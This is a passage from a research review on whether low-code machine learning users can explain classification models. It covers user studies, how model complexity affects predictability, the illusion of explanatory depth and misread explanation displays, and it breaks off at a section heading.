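A user who doesn't know why a model made a prediction might still notice that something has gone wrong. Detjen and colleagues tested whether beginners could spot problems at the planning stage. They asked 18 beginners, most with technical training, to design a workflow for predicting strokes from a table of patient records in which the researchers had planted problems. One column, filled in only for stroke patients, recorded whether the patient had survived for three months after the stroke. A model could use the filled cells to detect strokes almost perfectly in a test, but it would be useless in practice because the column can't be filled in before a stroke happens.

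Participants in one study first planned a machine learning workflow with any help they liked, including chatbots. They then revised it with a guide that asks about the problem and recommends suitable methods. The revised workflows were more complete and better ordered, and the average score rose from 5.67 to 7.78 points. But scores did not improve significantly on a quiz about specific choices, such as how to clean and split the data and which metric to use. In the ordering task, the guide helped more experienced participants more than it helped the less experienced ones, who needed help most.

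Detjen and colleagues reasonably worry that such a guide may lead users to assume that a plausible workflow is sound, but their confidence ratings offer little support for this. On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence rose only from 4.72 to 4.94, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 18 people, the study could also have missed a real increase of more than half a point. And since everyone used the guide second, the workflows may have improved partly because people were attempting the same task again.

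The same 18 people also compared the team's no-code builder, AI Sandbox, with a programming notebook. They found AI Sandbox more stimulating, but reported about the same workload for both. The researchers did not test what people understood after using each one.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied how business users judge finished analyses. Ten marketing, sales and business-development professionals, none of whom had worked in programming or data science, read eight analyses of sales data that a language model had produced by writing and running code. They saw the methods and results in plain English, with the code hidden. The participants had not requested the analyses, which covered sales amounts and involved no classification models. But like the credit officer when her tool finishes training, they had a result, a description of how a machine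 reached it, and a decision to make. This position is common, as 18 of 26 professionals in the research said they used tools such as ChatGPT to analyze data at least weekly.

Virk and Liu tried to make participants careful. They warned in every task that the AI often makes mistakes, offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 everyone received, and had participants restate the AI's method in their own words before criticizing it. Participants still missed a lot. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and just five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it looked for the best level of advertising and other factors only within the range the company had already tried. Nobody objected, though spending more than before is an obvious idea in marketing.

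Spotting these mistakes requires no statistics, but others were harder to spot. One analysis preferred a random forest to a simpler formula because its mean squared error was lower, at about 134 million. That figure is almost impossible to interpret because the errors are squared. Its square root, about 11,600, gives a rough idea of the size of a typical error, but a manager would still have to compare that with normal weekly sales to know whether the forecast was good. A marketing associate who read this analysis saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method and approved of "pitting two models against each other". Comparing models is sensible, but the better one may still be inaccurate.

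In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 other professionals new analyses, broken into clearly separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only these steps now noticed the mistake about the price range, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternatives for each step. People who saw alternatives found more flaws in four of the eight tasks and fewer in three. The groups are too small to show why, although two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

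Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence can't explain why people missed the flaws, since they had warned people and paid them to look for mistakes. But they report no confidence ratings, and a general warning about AI may not make people doubt their own checking. Someone can believe that the AI often makes mistakes and still feel sure that she has found all of them in the analysis in front of her. The study is good evidence that business users often miss flaws in a plain-English account of an analysis, but it doesn't show how sure they felt when they missed them.

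### What the studies measured

This research includes few real beginners. The studies of NovaClass, DashAI and CUVE had 26 in total, and the eight who used CUVE already knew some Python. People who write code can also misunderstand their models. No study had people build the same model with and without code and then compared their explanations, so it is unclear whether low-code tools widen the explanation gap.

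There is even less evidence about how complexity affects low-code users. The best evidence that complex models are harder to explain comes from experiments in which people received a finished model, and building the model themselves could strengthen or weaken that effect. The credit officer chose the table and the column to predict, so she may know more about her model than an outsider would, or she may only feel that she does.

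In the table below, the confidence column includes any rating or statement of how sure people were, and each entry gives its object.

| Study | Participants | Explanation accuracy | Perceived understanding | Confidence | Model complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thys and colleagues | 24, including 8 novices | No; tested diagnosis of poor performance | Yes: tool, process, data and metrics | Yes: own diagnosis and ability to train a model | Two kinds of classifier, but no comparison of understanding |
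| Abarca and colleagues | 20, including 10 novices | Unclear; spoken interpretations with no stated answer key | Yes: how the model works | Yes: trust in the system | Not varied |
| Kuppusami and colleagues | 16, including 8 non-experts | No | Only in comments | No | Not varied |
| Detjen and colleagues | 18, mostly technical beginners | No; tested workflow design and choice of methods | No | Yes: own workflow | Not varied |
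| Virk and Liu | 10, then 18 business users | No; tested detection of flaws | No | No | Not varied |
| Sun and colleagues | 19 experienced users | No | Only in interviews | Only in interviews | Not varied |

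## Why complex models are harder to explain

To check a refusal by hand, the credit officer would have to repeat every step the model took for that applicant. The number of steps varies widely, even among models with the same eight inputs.

| Model | Steps for one applicant |
| --- | --- |
| Decision tree with four levels of tests | At most 4 comparisons |
| Logistic regression | 8 multiplications, 8 additions and a threshold check |
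| Neural network with one layer of 16 units | 144 multiplications, 144 additions, 16 cut-offs and a threshold check |
| Random forest of 100 trees with ten levels each | Up to 1,000 comparisons and a vote |

The officer doesn't need to convert the total into a probability, because the probability is above 50% exactly when the total is above zero. In the network, each of the 16 units multiplies all eight inputs by its own weights, for 128 multiplications in all, and the output unit then multiplies the 16 results by 16 more weights. A second layer of 16 units would raise the number of multiplications from 144 to 400.

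Some of these steps are harder than others. The forest needs the most steps, but each is a simple comparison, so at three seconds each the officer could finish all 1,000 in 50 minutes. She would then know that the software had counted correctly, but she still wouldn't have a reason short enough to give the applicant.

### Why memory runs out early

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, which stores what they are currently thinking about. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites this limit as a reason to keep explanations small. A decision tree easily stays within the limit because the officer can forget each answer once she has taken the branch. The scoring formula requires her to remember a running total. The network produces 16 results that she needs for the final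 sum, about twice as many as she can hold.

People can think of several facts as a single item if they already have a name for the combination, which psychologists call chunking. An experienced lender may think of low income, high debts and no savings as "overstretched". Chunking helps less with a neural network, because nothing in ordinary training makes a unit's output match an idea that lenders have a name for.

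### Why one line is not enough

Writing things down solves the memory problem, but it doesn't help with interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The scoring formula's total has no interactions, but a network can have many.

Suppose one unit of the network subtracts half the applicant's monthly income, in thousands of euros, from the number of missed payments. It passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who earns €2,400 a month, one missed payment gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the unit passes on 0. Two missed payments give 0.8. For an applicant who earns €4,800, one missed payment gives −1.4 and two give −0.4, so the unit passes on 0 both times. The second missed payment therefore raises the unit's output by 0.8 for the poorer applicant but doesn't change it for the richer one.

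"Missed payments count against you" is then true only for some applicants, and the officer has to say which ones. Explaining one interaction takes one extra clause, but eight inputs form 28 pairs, and an interaction can involve more than two inputs. If each input had only two possible values and all of them interacted, a full description could need 256 entries, one for each combination (2^8), while the formula needs eight weights and a starting value.

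Decision trees have interactions too, since a test on one branch doesn't apply to people on another. In a small tree, the officer can see these interactions in the diagram.

### Following a calculation and predicting a change

All the experiments in this section gave people a finished model instead of having them build one.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more steps lead to more mistakes. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network. The models had two to five inputs, labeled with letters instead of names so that nobody could use outside knowledge. The tree came as a diagram, and the other two came as worksheets with blanks for every multiplication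 and sum.

Participants first worked out the model's output for one case, a strict form of forward simulation. The researchers then changed one input and asked for the new output. For the two worksheet models, participants could see their earlier calculation but had no blanks for a new one. Someone guessing would be right half the time on each task, and right on both tasks about a quarter of the time.

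| | Original case | Changed case | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the original case, people did not do significantly worse with the network than with the logistic regression, probably because a worksheet turns both into a series of small sums. On the changed case, their results with the network were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though most of them had just worked out its output correctly and had the numbers in front of them. Following a calculation evidently doesn't teach people what would change its result, which is often what a refused applicant wants to know. The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because people could retrace its diagram from the top.

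Slack and colleagues also counted the operations behind each answer. They counted three at each split in a tree: looking up the input, checking whether the branch has ended, and making the comparison. In their example tree, one case took five levels and 17 operations to reach an answer, and another took ten levels and 32 operations. Explanations of two cases from the same tree can therefore differ greatly in length.

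Among trees, participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Among logistic regressions and networks it showed no clear trend, but Slack and colleagues tested only a narrow range of operation counts for each, and the two ranges did not overlap. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of the kind of model. People consistently failed with the largest networks, which suggests a limit of around 100 operations, but no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large. The 16-unit network in the first table requires more than 100 multiplications alone. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network, and few loan offices would allow that much time.

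### What slows people down in a list of rules

Lage and colleagues tested only rule sets, which are lists of "if this, then that" statements, and varied what made them complex. They wrote the rules by hand about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, so participants could not rely on experience. Participants predicted the output, checked a suggested output, or said whether changing one fact would make a suggestion right or wrong. The team recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

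New concepts slowed people the most, each adding about six seconds to the time they took to answer correctly. The rules in a loan model, for example, might define a "stretched" borrower as someone with high debts or low savings, and then use that word in other rules. An extra line added about one second, and an extra term in a rule's output added about two. Lage and colleagues report that these two effects were statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no reliable difference. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, found a similar pattern.

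People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name, as a programmer usually would. Lage and colleagues suspect that separate definitions are harder to scan because the reader has to find two lines instead of one. If so, a low-code user who tidies a table by adding a "risk band" column may make the model's rules shorter but slower to follow.

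None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and had already removed those who couldn't do the task, so the difficulty showed up as extra time. When they set time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. An officer with a queue of applicants also works under time pressure, so complexity could still lead to mistakes. The type of question did affect accuracy. People made the most mistakes when they had to reason about a changed fact, which fits the poor results for changed cases with Slack's networks.

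Participants also rated the longer and more concept-heavy rule sets as harder to use, so people can notice complexity. But they had to work through each rule set before rating it, whereas users of a low-code tool get an answer without having to work through anything.

### When seeing more of the model makes people worse

Showing a model's weights can make it more transparent, but it also gives people more to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this effect, in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, a formula like the officer's except that its total is a price and is not used to assign a class. The findings therefore apply to classification only by analogy.

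Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and some didn't. The researchers constrained the two models to predict the same price for each apartment in the test, and everyone saw all eight facts about it. Any difference in behavior therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

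In the first experiment, participants guessed the price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions best. In a later, unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, the researchers found that people who saw all the weights of the eight-input model guessed worse than the other groups, including those who saw no weights.

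Visible weights also made people worse at noticing large mistakes. The last two apartments were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the weights corrected these prices less. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the whole United States.

The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model's. It returned in the fourth, but only among people who saw no message saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who were focused on the weights did not notice what was unusual about the apartment. The pattern fits this explanation, although they did not measure attention directly. A credit officer studying a list of weights might likewise miss an extra zero typed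 into the applicant's income.

This result concerns error detection, not explanation accuracy, but it still counts against the assumption that simple, visible models are easy to oversee. People also did not follow the simple, visible model's good predictions significantly more closely.

### Are simple models really easier?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) challenged the usual ranking of models in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 people who worked in real estate about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Both are classification tasks with real data.

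Each system had four versions: a decision tree with its diagram, a linear regression with its formula, a random forest, and a random forest with a SHAP display of each input's contribution. All four came with a general ranking of the inputs. Each person saw one simple model and one forest. For each model, they predicted one output and named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

People did not do significantly better with the simple models on either task. They also rated the simple models as more confusing, and in the housing survey they appeared to feel they understood them less. Bell and colleagues think the extra information overloaded people. In the school survey, people who said they were confused did worse at predicting the output, except with the forest without a SHAP display. This fits the overload theory, but people who struggle with such tasks may simply find them confusing.

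The tree's diagram misled many people into choosing the input at the top as the most important. An input's importance in a tree depends on how much all of its tests improve the predictions, so an input that appears several times lower down can be more important than the one at the top. In the housing survey, the 76 answers about the tree were split fairly evenly among three inputs, so at most 30 could have been right. Of the 84 people who saw the formula, 71 gave the same answer.

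These results don't show that forests are as easy to explain as trees. A single prediction per model is a weak test, and there could be real differences even though none were significant. The researchers used only four randomly chosen profiles in each survey, and their models were right more than 80% of the time. One of the inputs in the school survey was the student's first-year grade, and a teacher who knows nothing about the model can still guess that a student with poor grades is likely to fail. Bell and colleagues also concede that the question about the most important input confused some people, who answered about the one student whose profile they saw instead of the whole model.

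Bell and colleagues compare their participants to people who know what a television does but not how it makes a picture. Such knowledge could be enough to explain why a random forest rejected an application, if it included which changes to the application would reverse the output. But the researchers didn't ask about such changes in their survey.

### Complex algorithms that people can predict

In January 2026, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, proposed a different account of what makes an algorithm hard to predict. In their theory, the size of the calculation doesn't matter as long as the algorithm meets three conditions:

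- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes easily to mind for the people who see its results.
- It is compact, meaning that its behavior fits into a single concept, even if many quantities go into it. Likes, views and shares can all count as "popularity".
- It is aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way and so agree about particular cases.

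The researchers tested this on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each person saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked. Participants practiced predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback, and then made more predictions without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

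People were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20. The worst result among the five, 79.6%, was higher than the best among the other 20, 61.6%.

The amount of computation an algorithm used made little difference to how well people did. The five algorithms included sorting posts by date, which takes very little computation, and sorting them by writing quality as judged by GPT-4o, a large language model. People did badly with an algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, because hardly anyone thinks to look at commas.

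Another algorithm put well-written posts first if they had more likes than the median post, and last if they didn't. This is an extreme interaction, in which one input reverses the effect of another. People could predict the ranking by writing quality alone, but they got no more than about 60% right with the reversal, so adding one condition made the ranking harder to predict than all the computation inside a language model did.

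Predicting the ranking was easier than explaining it. Only 133 of the 1,250 people described their algorithm completely or almost correctly, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Since about 250 people had one of those five, many must have predicted well without being able to state the rule. People whose algorithm ranked posts by likes often said that shares and replies counted too. This mistake didn't hurt their predictions, because in the test pairs the post with more likes always had more shares and replies as well. One woman reached 87% by putting shorter posts first, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, shares and views.

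More than 50 people described adding features to their theory after a practice question proved it wrong. Theories with several features usually left out how the features combined, which made them hard to disprove, since some combination will fit almost any result. Popowski and colleagues believe this makes people overconfident, although many participants with wrong theories said they were unsure.

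The experiment is limited as evidence about loan models. It concerned rankings, not classes, and compared posts from the top and bottom of the ranking, which are easier to tell apart than two borderline applicants. The researchers chose clear examples of each condition, whereas a real model may partly meet all of them. Alignment also makes the result less surprising, because an algorithm that ranks posts as a person would is bound to be predictable once that person has guessed the concept. Popowski and colleagues did not test whether people could spot the algorithm's errors or explain particular decisions, which they say may require knowledge of its internal workings.

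### Which kinds of complexity matter

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their participants could succeed in different ways. Slack's participants had inputs called *a* and *b*, so they could only follow the model's steps, and they struggled with long calculations. People who judged students or social media posts could use a familiar idea instead of the model's calculation, so the size of that calculation mattered much less.

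The credit officer can predict her model's output more easily if its behavior matches an idea she already has, and less easily if one input changes or reverses the effect of another. The model's size is therefore a poor guide to how predictable she will find it. A forest of 100 trees may mostly refuse people whom any lender would call risky, and she could then predict most of its refusals by judging who is risky. A tree with only three tests could surprise her more often if it approves people with high debts only when they rent.

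Familiar ideas about lending can't explain the model's output for applicants on whom it disagrees with an experienced lender. These applicants have the best reason to ask for an explanation, and the loan officer can answer them only from what this particular model does. That is much harder if the model has many steps, many intermediate results to keep in mind, and concepts she has no name for. She can find the answer in a shallow decision tree by following a branch, but with a random forest or neural network she would have to test one change after another to find out what reverses the output. If such cases are rare, she may predict the model well for months before she meets one she can't explain.

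## Why people feel they understand models they cannot explain

An officer who predicts her model's outputs well for months gets no sign that she cannot explain the model. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake with household objects. People who use a zipper every day tend to feel they know how it works until someone asks them to explain it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can believe they understand how something works, then become less confident when they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. They wrote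 step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

People overestimated less when they rated their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of stories, such as film plots. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports no overestimation for procedures. People are therefore not equally overconfident about everything they know. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) also separates the illusion from general overconfidence. Feeling powerful made participants more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

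*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarizes four reasons that Rozenblit and Keil suggested for the difference. People overestimate how much they will remember of something they have seen. They also mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. An explanation of a mechanism has no obvious end point, whereas anyone can tell whether they have named a capital city. And most people rarely practice explaining complicated things.

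All four could apply to the credit officer. She can name her eight columns, she has seen a chart of them, and nobody has asked her to explain the model in full. Building the model, unlike explaining it, had a clear end, because the tool shows when training is finished. If the findings about household objects also apply to models, she may judge quite accurately whether she can build a model but still overestimate how well she can explain one.

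### What the falling ratings mean

Other researchers have found the illusion many times. Körner's team found it in three preregistered studies (with plans published beforehand) of 607 people in total. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) studied it in schoolchildren, and experts show it too. Researchers disagree about what a fall in ratings means.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that the first rating was too high because the question was vague. When people are asked how well they understand a zipper, they may think about what it is for and how to use it, but they then have to explain how its teeth lock. Some of the 83 students in the study rated their general understanding of 15 objects, and the others rated their understanding of how the objects physically work. Everyone later explained a zipper and an air pump. With the more specific question, the illusion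 disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper.

Questions about models have the same ambiguity. A loan officer who agrees that she "understands the model" may mean, correctly, that she knows it predicts who will repay. Some of the explanation gap in a survey could therefore come from the wording. A question about how the model reached a particular refusal would be less ambiguous.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), participants rated six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used mechanical devices, and the third added snow, earthquakes, trade and immigration. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

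| Average fall on the seven-point scale | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| Second experiment (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After explaining a zipper, people became less sure that they understood helicopters. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing at one explanation makes people doubt their knowledge more widely. But people's ratings of their understanding also fell in the control group, so some of the drop comes from asking twice. In the second experiment, ratings for the explained item fell only just significantly more than ratings in the control group (p = 0.046, testing for a difference in one direction only).

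The drops are small, about half a point or less, but they complicate any study in which a low-code user rates her understanding of a model, explains the model and then lowers her rating. She may have found a gap in her knowledge of the model, or she may feel less knowledgeable about everything. To tell which, a researcher would need a second group that rates its understanding twice without explaining the model, and a test of how accurate the explanations are.

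### The same test with a loan model

Chromik's team ran the closest equivalent study with a classification model, a random forest that predicted loan defaults. The model had 100 trees, used seven columns and was right for 83% of the cases held back to check it. Participants played private lenders on a lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each, and colored shading showed how much each entry had raised or lowered that risk. The shading came from SHAP, the feature attribution library that Google and AWS recommend. Participants could also load new requests or invent an applicant and see the prediction.

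Forty people recruited through a university took part by video call with a supervisor present, and another 107 took part online alone. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI, although everyone in the online group had a degree. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's inputs, a 4 meant they understood which inputs mattered more, and a 7 meant they also understood the effect of particular values and how the inputs interacted.

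| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups did poorly on the eight-question test. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group had lowered their ratings from the exploration stage.

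Ratings fell at different points in the two groups. Supervised participants became less sure when they had to write an explanation, as the people explaining zippers had. They spent nearly 11 minutes on it, while the online group spent less than seven. The online participants were about as confident after writing their explanations and taking the test as they had been before, and their ratings dropped only when they saw a score and the correct answers. Chromik and colleagues count both patterns as an illusion of explanatory depth, but the online result is closer to ordinary overestimation, which people correct when they see their results.

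Neither study had a control group that rated its understanding repeatedly without doing the tasks. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain why the online group's rating fell, because the rating hardly changed across three stages and then dropped by a whole point. The difficulty of the test is a more serious concern, because six of the questions asked for the predicted risk to within a fifth of the scale. A participant who knew which inputs mattered most could still fail those questions and then lower a rating that had been fair.

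In the first online rating, the average participant already claimed to know roughly which inputs mattered most, after spending up to five minutes looking at applicants and predictions without any explanation. Explanations then raised that rating by less than half a point, so much of the feeling of understanding evidently came from something other than the explanations.

Low-code users also see an accuracy score, have experience with the subject, can get explanations with a click and have built the model themselves. Each of these could add to their feeling that they understand the model.

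### A high accuracy score

A user who sees that her model is usually right may conclude that it reasons sensibly, and therefore that it reasons as she would. The officer's 87% supports at most the first conclusion, because it doesn't show which inputs the model used.

Studies of NovaClass and AutoML found that low-code users rely on these scores when deciding whether to trust or deploy a model. But neither finding shows that a high score made anyone feel they understood the model better.

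There is better evidence that people make the reverse mistake and take a feeling of understanding as a sign that the output is correct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people read answers from a large language model, mostly with some kind of explanation. When they found the model's reasoning helpful, they tended to believe that the reasoning was correct and that the answer must therefore be right. People became worse at detecting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

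*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a similar link in people who looked at explanation charts. When a language model added a written explanation, perceived understanding and trust both rose, and a statistical analysis connected the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. The researchers did not control how much people felt they understood, so the analysis cannot establish that this feeling caused the trust. If the two feelings influence each other, a high accuracy score might raise perceived understanding as well as trust, but that is a guess.

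### Knowing the subject instead of the model

A loan officer knows why people fail to repay. When the model rejects an applicant she would have rejected, she may assume it did so for the same reasons.

People can feel they understand a model they cannot explain because they can often predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. Popowski and colleagues point out that nobody needs to know the physics of refrigeration to use a refrigerator's controls, and that most people could predict which social media posts a large language model would classify as political. Each time a loan officer correctly predicts a model's output from her knowledge of borrowers, she could become more confident that she knows how the model works.

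Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested what happens when people lack such knowledge. They showed 96 English speakers a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits. Some digits were ordinary Arabic numerals, and others were in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were not expected to know. Each classification came with three similar images from the network's training data as an explanation, and participants judged whether the classification was correct.

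| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct classifications that people recognized as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors that people recognized as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for errors (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the Kannada errors, yet they rated the explanations of those errors as fairly helpful, and their trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly between the two scripts. Their trust apparently did not depend on whether they could check the model's work.

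Ford and Keane's study shows that knowledge of a subject helps people notice errors. It can't show that this knowledge creates a feeling of understanding, because they did not ask people how well they understood the network. An experienced lender would probably catch more of her model's mistakes than a newcomer would. She might then take this as proof that she understands the model, although her expertise in lending could alone explain it.

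Some of Chromik's participants brought their own beliefs to the model. In recordings of six people thinking aloud, those who saw an effect that contradicted their expectations looked for a memorable rule to explain it. One concluded that the model rated self-employed people in rural areas as high risk, and found this senseless. Such rules sometimes left out another input, such as gender, that had also affected the prediction. Some participants assumed that raising an input's value must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

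People can also predict a model's output correctly for the wrong reasons without knowing anything about the subject, though professional experience may make this mistake more tempting. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI sorted artificial line graphs into two classes. The graphs meant nothing outside the experiment. Some participants predicted the output accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

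### An explanation within reach

People may also feel they know something because they could easily look it up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that answers from search engines and AI systems encourage this feeling, and that it could grow if people overestimate a source's knowledge. Meyers and colleagues also mention internet access as a possible cause of the illusion of explanatory depth. A low-code tool with an explanations tab or a chatbot beside the settings offers the same kind of access, so an officer might feel she understands the refusal without opening the tab. This evidence comes from general psychology, and applying it to low-code tools is speculative.

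Reading an explanation can make people feel they understand a model, whether or not the explanation is true. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports a study in which people judged whether several kinds of text had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. They rated the model's own reasoning lowest, finding it helpful in only 56.5% of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations written separately, with no connection to how the AI had reached the answer. Readers can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they can't easily check whether it describes what the model did.

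Baer's experiment, which varied how correct the explanations were, supports this. Each graph had a highlighted region that supposedly marked what the AI had used. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without it. They did worse with 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct highlighting. Participants who gave higher ratings were reliably better at predicting the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. Users of real tools rarely know whether the explanations they see are correct.

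Ratings and tests also disagree about counterfactual explanations, which state what change to a case would have changed the output. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people consistently report understanding a system better after seeing them, but that several studies found no improvement in tests. The usual kind gives a single value, for example that an income of €3,000 would have led to approval. The researchers tried giving a range of values instead, and these explanations did improve understanding compared with a control group. However, there was little sign that people could then reproduce the AI's decisions by themselves. An explanation can therefore help a user with the case in front of her and leave her overestimating what she knows about the next one. (Misreading the charts can add to the problem, even when their figures are right.)

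### Having built the model oneself

People often think better of things they have made themselves. The officer may also feel that she understands the model because it would not exist without her.

The feeling of understanding is partly justified. A user who builds a model to screen applicants knows where the rows came from, what the columns mean and which applicants are missing, and a stranger given the finished model would know none of this. In an AutoML session, however, the software chooses the rule after she has made her choices. She knows which inputs the model could have used to refuse an applicant, but not which ones it did use.

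A low-code user may also confuse knowing how to operate the tool with knowing how the model works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes this confusion with ordinary devices. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Because the question can have either meaning, people can answer the harder question about mechanism as though it were the easier one about operation. The low-code user has just learned instructions that worked, so she already has an answer to the easier question.

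The evidence for this cause is the weakest. In the studies of DashAI, NovaClass and CUVE, every participant built a model, so there was no comparison group. A direct test would have one group build a classifier and give a second group the same classifier ready-made, along with the same facts about the data. If the builders rated their understanding higher but explained no more predictions correctly, building would have widened the explanation gap. If they also explained more predictions correctly, part of their higher rating would be justified.

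### Whether the feeling falls as models grow more complex

Most of these causes depend on things that stay the same when the software replaces a small decision tree with a large forest. The predictions below follow from these causes, but no study has tested them on low-code users.

| Possible cause | Where the evidence comes from | Perceived understanding as complexity rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
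| Being able to name the inputs | General psychology, and people shown a finished model | Stays flat if the inputs stay the same |
| A high accuracy score | Low-code users, but only for trust and reliance | Stays flat, or rises if the score improves |
| Knowledge of the subject | People shown a finished model | Stays flat until the outputs become surprising, then falls |
| An explanation within reach | General psychology, and people shown explanations | Stays flat if the display looks the same |
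| Having built the model | Mostly general psychology | Stays flat if the user's steps are the same |

The accuracy score could even strengthen the feeling of understanding. AutoML software chooses a more complex model when it scores better on the validation rows, so the officer might see accuracy rise from 85% with a decision tree to 89% with a random forest. If she treats accuracy as a measure of how well she understands a model, she will feel that she understands the forest better than the tree.

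Knowledge of the subject is the only cause in the table that predicts a fall in the feeling of understanding, and the fall depends on whether the model's outputs surprise the user, not on the model's size. Suppose the forest starts refusing people with high savings because of an interaction with the loan term. The outputs no longer match the officer's experience, so she has a reason to doubt that she knows the rule. She would have no such reason with a much larger model whose outputs still matched her experience.

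A user might also notice the complexity directly and, sensibly, lower her rating. Lage's participants noticed it in the rule sets they had to work through. But Bell's participants found the simple models more confusing than the forests, perhaps because only the simple models' workings were shown in full.

These two results suggest that people judge a model's complexity by how much they have to read. In a low-code tool, a decision tree and a random forest built from the same eight inputs can both appear as a chart with eight bars. If the tool also shows the tree's full diagram, users could feel that they understand the forest better than the tree.

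## How built-in explanation displays are misread

The meaning of the eight bars on such a chart depends on how the software calculated them. Three common kinds of display are permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP, and the no-code platform DashAI includes all three.

A toy model with two inputs illustrates the differences. It outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has a high income and no missed payments, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have no missed payments, and the two are independent. A quarter of applicants therefore meet both conditions, so the model's average output is 0.25.

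### What each display calculates

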